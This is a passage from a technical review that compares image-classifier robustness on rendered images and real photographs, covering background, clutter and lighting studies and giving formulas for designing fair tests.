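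The loss labeled "lost to pasting" includes effects other than that of the outline. Xiao and colleagues filled the hole left by the original object by tiling the picture with a strip of its own background, so the pasted pictures also contain repeated strips. The broad classes also make the test easier, because mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as correct.

It is unclear why the two networks differ so much. Xiao and colleagues found that training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and that training on more pictures made no noticeable difference. A tester therefore can't assume that the scene effect measured on one model will be the same in another model trained on similar photographs.

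Two of the paper's figures overstate the role of the background. The first is that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This counts every picture that the network got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, including those where the pasting caused the error. The second is that 87.5% of the objects have at least one background that makes the network name the background's class. With 450 test pictures per class, each object could be paired with up to 3,600 backgrounds from other classes. An independent chance of only about 0.06% that each background fools the network would be enough to produce the 87.5%. Some backgrounds fool networks far more often, however. The worst insect background fooled a network on 52% of the non-insect objects.

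A network trained on pictures with random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand) scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the originals, but somewhat worse on the originals. Part of the gain may come from seeing pasted pictures in training, so a network trained on Mixed-Same, which also has pasted edges, would be a fairer comparison.

### Scenes that fit less and less

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how badly an object fits its scene. They took 1,137 ImageNet photographs, removed the object from each and used software to fill the hole. They then pasted in objects from other classes, ranging from similar to very dissimilar. They measured dissimilarity using the final-layer weights of ten classifiers. Each class has its own list of weights in that layer, and the distance between two classes is the cosine distance between their lists, put on a common scale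 and averaged over the ten classifiers. On this measure, a bird is close to other birds and far from a television.

Top-1 accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs. The decline appeared in all 35 models, including CLIP, so learning from captions doesn't seem to prevent it. Every picture in the comparison has a pasted object, so the object's edge could explain the decline only if it were more visible in scenes that fit badly. Bersch and colleagues controlled for how abruptly the picture changes at that edge in another 30,000 pictures, and the decline remained.

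Two of their other results limit what a tester can conclude about household objects. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy as the objects became less similar, but some did the opposite. Nature scenes accounted for most of the harmful cases, while scenes with human surroundings were more often helpful. The curve also changed shape when the researchers measured distance by the meaning of the class names instead of by the classifiers' weights. The decline therefore depends on what classifiers treat as similar, and a tester who moves a kettle from a kitchen to a bedroom may not see it.

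Six of the models also named the removed object correctly in an average of 13.3% of the emptied scenes. Some of these correct answers may come from traces of the object, since software that fills a hole can put back something typical of the scene. Xiao and colleagues avoided such software for this reason, citing a program that fills a gap in a flower with an insect.

Clutter may explain some of the errors on pasted objects. Bersch and colleagues found that one vision transformer gave the wrong final answer for some pictures even though many patches pointed to the right object. Giving those patches more weight recovered up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. But most of the extra errors in scenes that didn't fit the object came from pictures where few patches pointed to it.

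### Animals in unusual places

Natural photographs have no pasted edges. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app on which people record wildlife. One part shows each animal in its usual surroundings, and the other shows it somewhere less common, such as a polar bear on grass. Its designers made the dataset to reveal weaknesses of CLIP and similar models.

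Every CLIP model tested on it does more than 5 points worse in the unusual surroundings, according to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). That paper also tested the models with OCCAM, which isolates the object from its background before classifying it. If the background caused the gap, OCCAM should have reduced it, but it hardly did for two of the models, which still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points. The pictures of the animals themselves must therefore differ in some way between the two parts.

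*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests which groups of pixels affect CLIP's answer by hiding them, and concludes that the errors came more from viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species than from the background. This is plausible, because nobody photographed the same bear against both backgrounds. A bear on grass may also be further away, facing another way or partly hidden by a bush.

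The gap of 5 to 10 points is therefore a poor estimate of the scene effect. It may be too high if the animals in unusual places were also harder to see, and the two critiques suggest that it is too high for some models. These results also apply only to models that match a picture with a list of labels, as CLIP does. A chat model that can describe the picture before answering might behave differently.

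### Cropping the pictures in ObjectNet

ObjectNet consists of photographs of real objects in real homes, so its pictures contain clutter but no edges left by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Borji tested how much the surroundings matter by cropping each picture to a box around the labelled object before giving it to the classifiers. They scored about 10 to 15 points higher than in the results published by Barbu and colleagues, recovering part of the 40 to 45 points that classifiers lose on ObjectNet.

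When Borji ran both versions with his own code, the gain was larger, at 20 to 30 points. His scores on the whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because Barbu and colleagues averaged the classifier's answers over several altered copies of each picture. The larger gain is the difference between scores produced by the same code, while the smaller one measures how much of the published loss cropping recovers. Some objects gained much more than average, such as bananas, which went from 26.88% on whole pictures to 70.3% in boxes.

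D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues, whose own experiments come up below, cite this result as showing that much of the ObjectNet loss comes from the background. It doesn't quite show that, because cropping changes at least three things:

- It removes most of the scene.
- It removes other objects that the classifier could have named, perhaps correctly.
- It enlarges the labelled object, because the classifier scales every picture to the same size.

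Borji measured the box around the object in 1,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have traced the outlines of objects. The box filled 32.7% of the picture on average, so cropping to it would make the object about three times as large in area. If ObjectNet is similar, size alone might account for much of the gain, since models lost more than 20 points when the size changed in the renders by Ibrahim and colleagues.

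Cutting along the outline of the object removes the background that remains inside the box. Borji tried this on COCO pictures, not on ObjectNet. He fine-tuned one ResNet-18 on whole pictures, another on boxes and a third on outlined objects against black, and they scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% respectively. The comparison between boxes and outlines is more relevant to background, because the object seems to stay the same size. But the test had only 300 pictures, so the 2.3-point difference is about seven pictures, and Borji adjusted the training to get the best test score for each version. Outlines may help a little, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

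Other objects in the picture don't explain the whole ObjectNet loss either. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Clutter should harm a detector less because it doesn't have to choose one object per picture, but one detector still scored only 23.9 on ObjectNet pictures from 29 shared categories, compared with 51.2 on COCO. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because only one object in each ObjectNet picture is labelled with a box. If the detector also found a second, unlabelled chair, that would count as a mistake.

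A better test would crop the object, shrink the crop back to its original size and place it on plain grey. Comparing this version with the whole picture would show the effect of the surroundings, and comparing it with the enlarged crop would show the effect of size. The crop's border would still be visible, but no more so in the small version than in the large one. This test would not separate the effect of the scene from that of the clutter, and neither does ObjectNet's sorted gap between rooms, which is compatible with anything from 0 to 9 points.

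### Real objects against backdrops and in rooms

*CURE-OR* (Temel, Lee and AlRegib, 2018) comes closest to moving a real object from one background to another. It contains photographs of 100 objects against five backgrounds: a white backdrop, flat pictures of a kitchen and a living room, a real living room, and a real office. Five cameras mounted side by side on a bar took the photographs.

For *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2019) sent pictures of 23 of the objects to two commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. Both services did best on the white backdrop, less well on the flat kitchen and living room, and worst in the real rooms. The paper reports the accuracies only in a graph, so they can't be compared exactly with the losses on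 renders.

The living room is the most useful background to compare because it appears both as a flat picture and as a real place. If a sofa in the background leads to the wrong label, it should do so in both, so the further loss in real rooms points to a cause other than the kind of scene. Temel and colleagues attribute the loss to complex surroundings and note that the flat backdrops are out of focus, which makes the object stand out. But the lighting also differs, since the backdrops stood in a small photo studio and the rooms had their own light.

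The scoring may exaggerate the effect of clutter, because the two services label whatever they find in a picture. If one correctly lists a desk, a monitor, a window, a lamp and a chair, the mug in front of them doesn't make the top five, even if the service recognized it. The published order is also based partly on pictures that the researchers had blurred, darkened or degraded in other ways, and a busy background may lower accuracy more in those pictures than in clean ones.

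Temel and colleagues could predict accuracy from how much a picture's features differ from those of the same object in front of the white backdrop. The rank correlation was as high as 0.94 with features from a neural network. But because a plain count of colours reached 0.91 for the Microsoft service and there were only five backgrounds, the correlation may show little more than that white is the easiest background and rooms are the hardest.

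CURE-OR also raises a doubt about tests with cut-outs. Bersch and colleagues found that cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds scored 12 to 16 points lower than the original photographs, whereas real objects in CURE-OR did best on white. The results probably differ partly because the original photographs showed objects in scenes that helped identify them, while an office doesn't help identify a toy. But the cut-outs also lacked shadows and had artificial outlines, so a tester shouldn't assume that a cut-out on white is equivalent to a photograph on white.

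### A classifier that looks at the road

In CO3D's walk-around videos, motorcycles are mostly outdoors and couches are mostly in living rooms. *PeRFception* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 on these videos and used Grad-CAM++, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. For many outdoor scenes, it highlighted the background. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't report how often this happened.

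Jeong and colleagues also rebuilt each video as a 3D scene with separate layers for the object and its surroundings, so they could render the object in front of the background from another video. They trained networks on these renders, replacing the background in none, half or all of the training pictures. The table gives top-1 accuracy on CO3D photographs of objects that were not used in training.

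| Network | Trained on photographs | Renders, 0% replaced | Renders, 50% replaced | Renders, 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.83% | 84.12% | 84.83% | 83.60% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.75% | 85.67% | 86.40% | 85.11% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 89.51% | 87.49% | 88.12% | 87.09% |

Replacing half of the backgrounds raised scores by less than a point, and replacing all of them gave slightly lower scores than replacing none. Training on renders instead of photographs lowered scores by 2 to 3 points, which is more than any effect of the backgrounds.

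The networks could have relied on the background and still produced this result, because the test videos have the same link between object and place as the training videos. A network that recognizes motorcycles by the road behind them would still do well on the test, and learning to ignore the road could even lower its score. This may be why replacing half of the backgrounds worked best, since the network then saw varied backgrounds without losing the useful link entirely. To measure how much the networks relied on the background, Jeong and colleagues would have had to replace the backgrounds in the test pictures too, which their 3D scenes make possible.

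### Backgrounds that carry no information

A background can also cause errors when it has no link to the label and is no different in the test from the training. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) studied how many examples a network needs to learn to ignore such a background. If $A(n)$ is the test accuracy after training on $n$ examples, one way to write their measure of data efficiency is

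$$E = \frac{1}{\ln n_{\max} - \ln n_{\min}} \int_{\ln n_{\min}}^{\ln n_{\max}} A(n)\, d(\ln n)$$

This is the average height of the learning curve, and it equals 1 only if the network is always right, however few examples it has seen. They used the logarithm of the number of examples where that number covered several orders of magnitude.

One experiment put handwritten digits on photographs of places. With 20 training examples per digit, a larger area of background clearly lowered accuracy. With more examples, the difference almost disappeared. Another used photographs of dogs, on the assumption that the background doesn't reveal the breed. (This is probably not quite true of sled dogs.) A ResNet-18 learned from the original pictures, or from versions in which the researchers had done one of the following:

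- painted the background black
- also moved the dog to the centre
- also scaled it to half the size of the picture
- cropped the picture to the dog and enlarged it

The network learned least efficiently from the original pictures and most efficiently from the cropped ones. Centring and scaling the dog made hardly any difference once the background was black. The cropped version has the same problem as Borji's boxes, because the dog is larger. Comparing the original with the black background avoids this problem, since the dog has the same size and position in both. The result is also reassuring about pasted edges. The black background leaves a sharp outline, but the network still learned better with it, presumably because the outline was also present in training.

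This result could explain the rendered finding without assuming that the model learned a shortcut. A model trained on objects against only one background has had no chance to learn what to ignore, so almost any new background could reduce its accuracy. D'Amario and colleagues also found that learning to ignore the background took more examples than learning to handle changes in the dog's position and size.

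### What photographs support, and the missing test

The direction of the background effect found in rendered images holds up well in real photographs, so the effect is not just a product of computer graphics. In CURE-OR, real objects are harder to recognize in rooms than in front of a plain backdrop, with no pasting involved. Recognition is also less accurate when objects cut out of real photographs are placed in scenes that don't fit them.

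The photographic tests above do not confirm the size of the loss, however. The scene effect in ImageNet-9 was 6 to 14 points for most networks, and up to 22 for the weakest one trained on the nine classes. Those figures measure the effect of a scene that points to the wrong label, which the renders by Ibrahim and colleagues mostly excluded. Their claim is also about models that have learned objects on a single background, and none of the photographic tests trained a model that way.

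iLab-20M could provide such a test in spite of its printed scenery, which matches the type of toy. A tester would train a network on toys in front of one of the plain backdrops and test it on new toys in front of another, with the angle and lamp unchanged. This would show how much an unfamiliar background costs when it has no scene and no clutter. Testing the same network on the printed landscapes would then show how much detail in the background adds.

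Separating all three effects requires new photographs. Each object would appear in a typical and an untypical place, and in each place with and without other things around it. The camera, the distance and the lamps would stay the same throughout. The photographer would also take each setting without the object, so that the tester could paste in a cut-out of it at the same position and size. Let $A_{s,k}$ be the accuracy on photographs in place $s$ (typical $t$ or untypical $u$) with clutter $k$ (0 for none, 1 for some), and $A'_{s,k}$ the accuracy on the pasted versions. The three effects are then

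$$\text{scene} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(A_{t,k} - A_{u,k}\right), \quad \text{clutter} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left(A_{s,0} - A_{s,1}\right), \quad \text{edge} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{s,k}\left(A_{s,k} - A'_{s,k}\right)$$

The cut-out should come from a photograph taken in a different setting, as in an ordinary pasted picture. For 100 objects, this takes 400 photographs with the object and 400 without it. If the scene effect varied between objects with a standard deviation of 35 points, the average would have a standard error of 3.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a loss of 6 points from one of 22, but not from one of 10.

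## Lighting

A change of lighting can mean moving a lamp, dimming it or changing its colour. Some researchers also include changes to camera settings, which make a picture brighter or darker without changing the lamps. A classifier may work well under one of these changes and fail under another, so two studies of "lighting" may have little in common.

In photographs, room light seems to affect pretrained models less than viewpoint does, as long as the camera adjusts its exposure. Networks trained on each object under only a few lights lose much more accuracy when the light changes.

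### What changes in the picture

For a matt surface, the brightness that a camera records at one point in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) is roughly

$$I_c = H\,\rho_c \sum_{l} V_l\, L_{l,c}\, \max(0,\; n\cdot\omega_l), \qquad H \propto \frac{s\,t}{a^2}$$

Here $\rho_c$ is the share of that colour the surface reflects, and $L_{l,c}$ is the strength of lamp $l$ in that colour. The surface faces in direction $n$, and the lamp lies in direction $\omega_l$. $V_l$ is 1 if the lamp's light reaches the point and 0 if something blocks it. The exposure $H$ depends only on the camera. It rises with the ISO setting $s$ (the sensor's sensitivity) and the shutter time $t$, and falls with the f-number $a$, which is higher for a smaller lens opening.

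If every lamp dims by half, automatic exposure can restore the brightness by doubling $H$, though this adds some noise or blur. Changing the lamp colour affects the three channels by different amounts, and automatic white balance can undo part of that. But under a pure red lamp the green and blue channels record almost no signal, and no camera setting can recover it. Moving a lamp changes the shading and shadows, which exposure can't correct.

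The studies change different parts of this formula. The iLab-20M rig mainly varies the direction of the light. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the colour of a lamp in their renders, and Alcorn and colleagues changed its brightness. The largest photographic tests change the camera's settings and the room light around a flat picture.

### Room light and camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off. The test half of the resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 1,000 pictures. Each picture has five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings under each lighting condition.

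With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed the accuracy of four pretrained models by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. A ResNet-50, for example, scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. With the same manual settings for both lighting conditions, the difference reached 11.7 to 18.2 points, depending on the model. Those are the largest differences among 27 settings, so they overstate the effect at a typical setting. But with 1,000 pictures per setting, chance would account for only about 5 points.

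The camera settings mattered far more than the lamps. With the lamps on, the ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst. The brightest combination of ISO, shutter time and f-number would make a picture about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest would, so many of these pictures must be nearly black or nearly white. With the lamps off, the best settings gave 78.5%, which suggests that the lamps made little difference when the exposure suited the model.

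A screen produces its own light, so room lamps can only add to it. To give the lamps more effect, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed printed pictures instead of a screen. They lit the prints with two lamps in six combinations of brightness and named the collection ImageNet-ES-Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adapting cameras to models that combine vision and language, describes the prints as more realistic for testing ambient light.

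Twelve pretrained models averaged 90.7% on the original pictures but only 34.2% on the photographed prints with automatic exposure. It would be easy to read this as a loss of 56 points to lighting, but most of it probably has other causes. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the pictures again and photographed them in four ways, using automatic exposure and a lamp at five strengths from 1% to 100%. The same twelve models were tested on every version:

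| Version of the 20 pictures | Average accuracy, automatic exposure |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse, as released | 28.43% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.89% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.31% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61% |

Print size and zoom changed accuracy by more than 30 points under the same lamp. The released version scored lower still. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for the large white page, leaving the small picture on it too dark, but they can't check this without the uncropped photographs.

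The paper doesn't report accuracy at each lamp strength, so accuracy at the dimmest could be much lower than the overall 87.61%. If all the errors occurred at 1% strength, accuracy there would be only 38%.

ImageNet-ES-Diverse includes a result partly broken down by light. Baek and colleagues built a program called Lens, which tries all 27 manual settings and keeps the photograph on which the model is most confident. Under three of the six lights, a ResNet-50 trained with extra image distortions scored between 63.9% and 66.5% on these photographs. With automatic exposure or one fixed setting, it scored between 20% and 48.6% under the same lights. Changing the lamps therefore seems to change the score by only two or three points when the exposure suits the model, much as in ImageNet-ES.

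A flat print can't show the effect of a lamp's direction, because the shadows in the photograph stay in place when the lamp moves. Yuan and colleagues ran a small test with miniatures of a dog, a frog and two cars under reflected light, front light and backlight. The twelve models tested averaged 62.5% with automatic exposure. Each model had only 12 combinations of object and light, so one error changes its score by more than 8 points, and the paper doesn't report separate scores for the three lights.

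When the researchers kept the best of 288 exposures for each object, light and model, accuracy rose to 97.92%. But a program that guessed at random 288 times would be right at least once in about 88% of cases, because the test accepts any of 118 dog labels, 12 car labels or 3 frog labels out of 1,000. The result therefore doesn't show that the right exposure solves the problem of light from behind.

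### Why a model can record the lamp and ignore it

Borji and colleagues could identify the lamp from AlexNet's features with 100% accuracy. Yet when they trained a classifier on toys for use on ImageNet photographs, varying the lighting helped least. These findings are compatible because a network can store information that it doesn't use to choose a label.

Suppose that $h$ is the list of features for a picture and that a change of lamp moves it to $h+\Delta$. If the classifier scores category $a$ with weights $w_a$ and category $b$ with weights $w_b$, its choice between them changes from $a$ to $b$ only if

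$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (w_a - w_b)\cdot (h+\Delta) < 0$$

A large $\Delta$ doesn't change the choice if it points in a direction that these weights ignore. A classifier with different weights can still use that direction to identify the lamp.

In an invented example, each image has two features, the first identifying the vehicle and the second identifying the lamp. A boat has the features (2, 0) under one lamp and (2, 5) under another, while a tank has (−2, 0) and (−2, 5). Both the vehicle and the lamp can be read from these features with perfect accuracy. Changing the lamp moves the features by 5, while replacing the boat with the tank moves them by only 4. Embedding distance would therefore make the lamp look more important than the vehicle, although changing the lamp has no effect on how accurately the vehicle is identified.

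Borji and colleagues compared two layers of AlexNet, pool5, which is the last before the fully connected layers, and fc7, which is the last before the labels. Both were good for naming the toy, but pool5 was much better for predicting the lamp and the angles, so AlexNet seems to have lost much of this information by fc7. The test on ImageNet photographs used fc7, so the classifier may have received nearly identical inputs for pictures of one toy under several lamps and learned little from them.

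The classifier may also have been able to identify the lamp from the background alone. Each lamp stood at a fixed corner, so it probably brightened the same part of the printed scenery every time. This would explain why a classifier trained to predict the lighting of boats, buses, tanks and UFOs did about as well on Formula 1 cars, which were not in its training data. By contrast, predictions of rotation and camera position were less accurate on the cars.

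Neither the lamp prediction nor the training test measures how much accuracy a pretrained classifier loses when the lamp moves. A tester could measure this by running one on the same iLab toys under each of the four single lamps, with the angle, camera, focus and scenery unchanged.

### Objects learned under a few lights

Sakai and colleagues tested lighting with photographs of five household goods: a stuffed dolphin, a stuffed whale, a metal basket, an imitation plant and a cup. A robot arm moved the camera to five positions around each object, and the researchers also turned the object in steps of 18 degrees and placed it in two ways. They lit it with either ceiling lights or a white, red, green or blue spotlight 23 centimetres in front of it. Switching from the ceiling lights to a spotlight changes the direction of the light as well as its colour, while switching between spotlights mainly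 changes the colour.

Each network learned from 800 photographs that showed each object under two, three or four of the five lights. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower under the lights missing from an object's training photographs when training included two lights per object, and still more than 10 points lower when it included four. The exact values appear only in graphs.

Each of the five categories contains only one object, so the network was tested on the same cup it was trained on, under unfamiliar light. That makes the loss more striking, but several features of the experiment would have increased it. The researchers chose lamp settings so that the lighting "makes a sufficient difference in the learning experiments". They also trained the networks from scratch and did not artificially alter the colours of the training pictures, although developers often do. With so few pictures,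 a network could easily learn to recognize the plant by its green colour, but a green plant looks almost black under a red lamp.

The light could also act as a shortcut, as the angle could in the iLab grid. A network trained on images of every object except the cup under the red lamp can learn that red light means "not the cup". This probably also explains the loss of about 50 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found after varying the lamp colour for only half of the categories. Their loss of 2 to 3 points came from training with one lamp colour, which couldn't help predict the label. The larger loss in the photographs is therefore not evidence against that result.

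The training changes that Sakai and colleagues tried on the CarsCG renders also reduced the loss of accuracy here. With three lights per object, the penalty for differing activity raised accuracy under the missing lights by about 20 points. With longer training, accuracy on the missing combinations kept rising long after accuracy on the familiar ones had levelled off.

Training on varied photographs can also help a pretrained model, at least on photographs of the same kind. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and tested it on ImageNet-ES. Its accuracy was 49.6% after training on ordinary pictures, 50.4% when the colours of those pictures were digitally changed, and 55.8% when half of the training pictures were photographs of a screen taken under varied lights and camera settings. Part of the 6-point gain over ordinary pictures may come from training on photographs of a screen, whatever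 the settings. Training on screen photographs taken with one good setting would show how much the variety contributed.

### Small changes to rendered lamps

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, compared lighting with viewpoint as sources of error in renders. They trained seven networks on about half a million renders of objects in 11 categories, seen from random camera positions under one to four lamps. Eleven numbers describe each lamp's position, aim, size and colour. Starting from a render that the network labelled correctly, they searched for a small change to either the camera or the lamps that caused a mistake, staying within the range covered in training.

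For a ResNet-18, the search found an error near 71% of the renders by moving the camera and near 42% by changing the lamps. The camera caused more errors in all seven networks, with success rates of 45% to 86%, compared with 25% to 65% for the lamps. The gap ranged from 5 to 34 points. When the search succeeded, the lamp changes were also about three to four times as large on average, measured as a share of the available range. (This is a rough comparison, since moving a lamp across 1% of its range isn't equivalent to moving a camera across 1% of its range.)

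We can learn little from these rates about how much accuracy falls under an ordinary change of light. The ResNet-18 was already wrong on 25% of random renders of the objects it had trained on, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the cameras and lights that caused errors. A search that tries many conditions is therefore likely to find a mistake nearby. The researchers also gave every object the same plain material, so the networks couldn't use an object's own colours to recognize it.

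There is no photographic comparison yet for the lamp result. Madan and colleagues repeated the camera search on ImageNet photographs, using software that creates slightly different views from a single picture, but the software can't change the lighting.

### Lighting compared with viewpoint

The table puts the main lighting results together. The last column contains different measures, so the numbers are not all comparable.

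| Pictures | What changes | Classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES, automatic exposure | Ceiling lamps on or off | Pretrained | 2.4 to 4.4 points |
| ImageNet-ES, fixed exposure | Ceiling lamps on or off | Pretrained | 11.7 to 18.2 points at the most affected setting |
| ImageNet-ES, lamps on | Camera settings | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 74.5 points between best and worst |
| Photographs by Sakai and colleagues | Lamp colour, and ceiling light or spotlight | Trained on four of five lights per object | Loss of more than 10 points |
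| Renders by Ibrahim and colleagues | Lamp colour | Trained on one lamp colour | Loss of 2 to 3 points |
| Renders by Madan and colleagues | Position, aim, size and colour of lamps | Trained on the full range of lights | Error found near 25% to 65% of correct renders |

For pretrained models, the photographs tentatively support the rendered finding that lighting matters less than viewpoint. Switching a room light lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, while the rough estimates for viewpoint were 5 to 13 points. However, these figures come from different pictures, and the lighting tests used a screen, which is less affected by room light than a real object is. The order can reverse if the camera doesn't adjust, because an object in an almost black photograph is hard to recognize from any angle. The finding should therefore be limited to ordinary indoor light and a camera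 that exposes the object properly. Photographs from ALOI could extend it to lamp colour and direction on real objects.

For models trained on few lights, the photographs don't confirm the rendered finding that unfamiliar viewpoints hurt more than unfamiliar lighting. Even with most combinations in training, Sakai and colleagues' networks lost more than 10 points under unfamiliar light on the household goods, while the paper mentions no such loss from unfamiliar angles on the iLab toys. These results suggest the opposite order, but the amount of data could explain the difference. The iLab networks had 18,000 training photographs, about 600 per combination, while the household-goods networks had 800, about 40 per combination.

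The household photographs could provide a much fairer comparison, because they show every object at 20 angles under all five lights. Keeping five angles, 72 degrees apart, would leave 1,250 photographs of the five goods. One network would train with one light missing for each object, and another with one angle missing. Each would have 1,000 photographs for training and validation and 250 for the test. If the network with missing lights still lost more accuracy, the difference in data between the two earlier experiments could not be the reason.

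## Deciding whether the rendering or the photographs are at fault

When a classifier fails on renders but works on photographs, either set of images could be at fault. The graphics may cause the failure, but photographs can also hide an effect or produce one unrelated to the factor being tested. The tester therefore has to check both sets before interpreting a disagreement or trusting an agreement.

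### Four outcomes

The claim should give the smallest drop that counts as the effect, which we can call $t$. If $D$ is the measured drop in one set of images and $\mathrm{SE}$ its standard error, then that set shows the effect if

$$D - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > t$$

and lacks it if $D + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} < t$. Anything in between is undecided. Without the second condition, a test on five mugs could "refute" almost any claim, because it would rarely find a clear drop. When both sets give a clear answer, there are four possible outcomes:

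| Renders | Photographs | Likely reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The graphics didn't cause the failure, which may come from a shortcut | Did the background, light or size change along with the factor? Can people recognize the same views? |
| Effect | No effect | Artifact of synthesis | Do the photographs cover the same range and classes? Do they show enough objects? Did accuracy have room to fall? Had the model trained on the photographs? |
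| No effect | Effect | The renders missed a real failure, or something else changed in the photographs | Did anything else change? Were the renders too easy? |
| No effect | No effect | The claim is wrong for this model | Does an older model that is known to fail still fail on these images? |

**If both the renderings and the photographs show the effect**, the graphics aren't the only cause, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on a shortcut. The tester still has to find the feature the model relies on and show that changing it changes the label. Leclerc and colleagues did this with a rendered coffee mug. Their classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, which looks like an effect of viewpoint. They suspected the problem was that the mug was empty, since mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they rendered various mixtures of water, milk and coffee inside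 it. The prediction stayed the same for all the liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely prediction, while water and milk shifted predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "cup".

The same mug could also make a failure look like a rendering artifact when it isn't one. If the photographed mugs were full of coffee and the rendered ones empty, the classifier might fail from above only on the renders. The missing coffee would cause the failure, so better graphics wouldn't fix it.

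A drop that appears only in the renders needs the most checking, because almost any weakness in the photographs can produce this result. The tester should first recompute the rendered drop using only the classes and angles that the photographs cover. If the drop disappears from the renders too, the two sets agree where they overlap, and the rest of the claim is untested.

Accuracy on the photographs also needs room to fall. With $K$ equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy of $1/K$, so the largest drop one can normally expect is

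$$D_{\max} = A(v_0) - \frac{1}{K}$$

where $A(v_0)$ is the accuracy at the baseline value. A classifier that starts at 40% with four labels can lose about 15 points, so it can't confirm or refute a claim of 30.

The number of objects matters as well. If the drop varies between objects with a standard deviation $s$, and the true drop lies a distance $\Delta$ from the threshold $t$, a test needs roughly

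$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

objects to have an 80% chance of a clear answer. With $s = 25$ points and $\Delta = 10$, that is 49 objects.

A drop on photographs that is clearly below $t$ may still be greater than zero. If the drop is 40 points on renders and 12 on photographs, a claim of "at least 20" fails on the photographs, but the drop on renders is only partly an artifact. The tester should report how much of it remains on photographs.

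If an effect appears only in the photographs, the likely cause is something else that changes along with the factor being tested, such as a hand that covers more of the object at some angles or a window that comes into view behind it. Changes in the object's size are among the easier ones to remove. For the rotation clips in Toybox, *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023) reports that boxes around the object are available once per second, or about every 36 degrees of rotation. Cropping to these boxes keeps the object at about the same size, although the hand stays in the picture.

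The renders may also have been too easy. A classifier can still recognize an object centered on a white background after a large rotation, but the same rotation may cause an error in a messy room. Repeating the rendered sweep with clutter added would test this.

Cases where neither the renderings nor the photographs show the reported drop in performance will probably become more common as testers apply claims from 2018 to 2024 to newer models. Running an older classifier on the same images is a useful control. If it also shows no drop, the images are too easy or the range of conditions is too narrow. If it fails as expected, the newer model has probably improved.

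### Photographs also differ from one another

Researchers call it domain shift when a classifier loses accuracy on a different kind of picture from those it learned from. The rendering gap is one example, but a classifier can lose just as much accuracy going from one set of photographs to another. Borji and colleagues trained simple classifiers on AlexNet features to distinguish boats, tanks, buses and trains. One learned from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, one from 2,000 photographs of toys in iLab-20M, and one from 1,000 of each.

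| Trained on | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on toys |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 96.48% | 55.6% |
| Toy photographs | 66.92% | 96.90% |
| Half of each | 94.42% | 93.94% |

The classifier trained on ImageNet lost 41 points on the toys, and the one trained on toys lost 30 points on ImageNet. Neither test used computer graphics. If the toys had been renders, many readers would have taken the 41-point drop as proof that the classifier couldn't handle computer graphics.

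Borji and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to differences in texture and image statistics. These probably contribute, but the toy photographs also include many views from above and have printed maps as backgrounds. The toy "trains" are wagons, whereas ImageNet's trains may include locomotives. The 41 points therefore reflect differences in viewpoint, background and the meaning of the label as well as style.

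On each set, the mixed classifier came within 3 points of the classifier trained on that set alone. AlexNet's features therefore contained enough information to name the vehicles in both kinds of picture, but the classifiers trained on one kind had learned a rule that didn't work well on the other. So a low score on toys is weak evidence that a network can't recognize their shapes.

In a viewpoint test, a domain shift that lowers accuracy equally at every angle does not change the measured drop between angles, and neither does a constant rendering gap. But the shift lowers the starting accuracy, which limits how far accuracy can fall. The ImageNet classifier started at 55.6% on the toys, and chance with four labels is 25%, so it could lose only about 31 points before reaching chance. These photographs therefore could not reproduce a 40-point drop measured on renderings.

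A 2016 study compared renders with two sets of photographs as training data for networks that estimate which way a car is facing. The photographs came from PASCAL3D+ and from CMU-Car, a set of street photographs, and the renders were made from 90 detailed car models. The table gives the median error in degrees.

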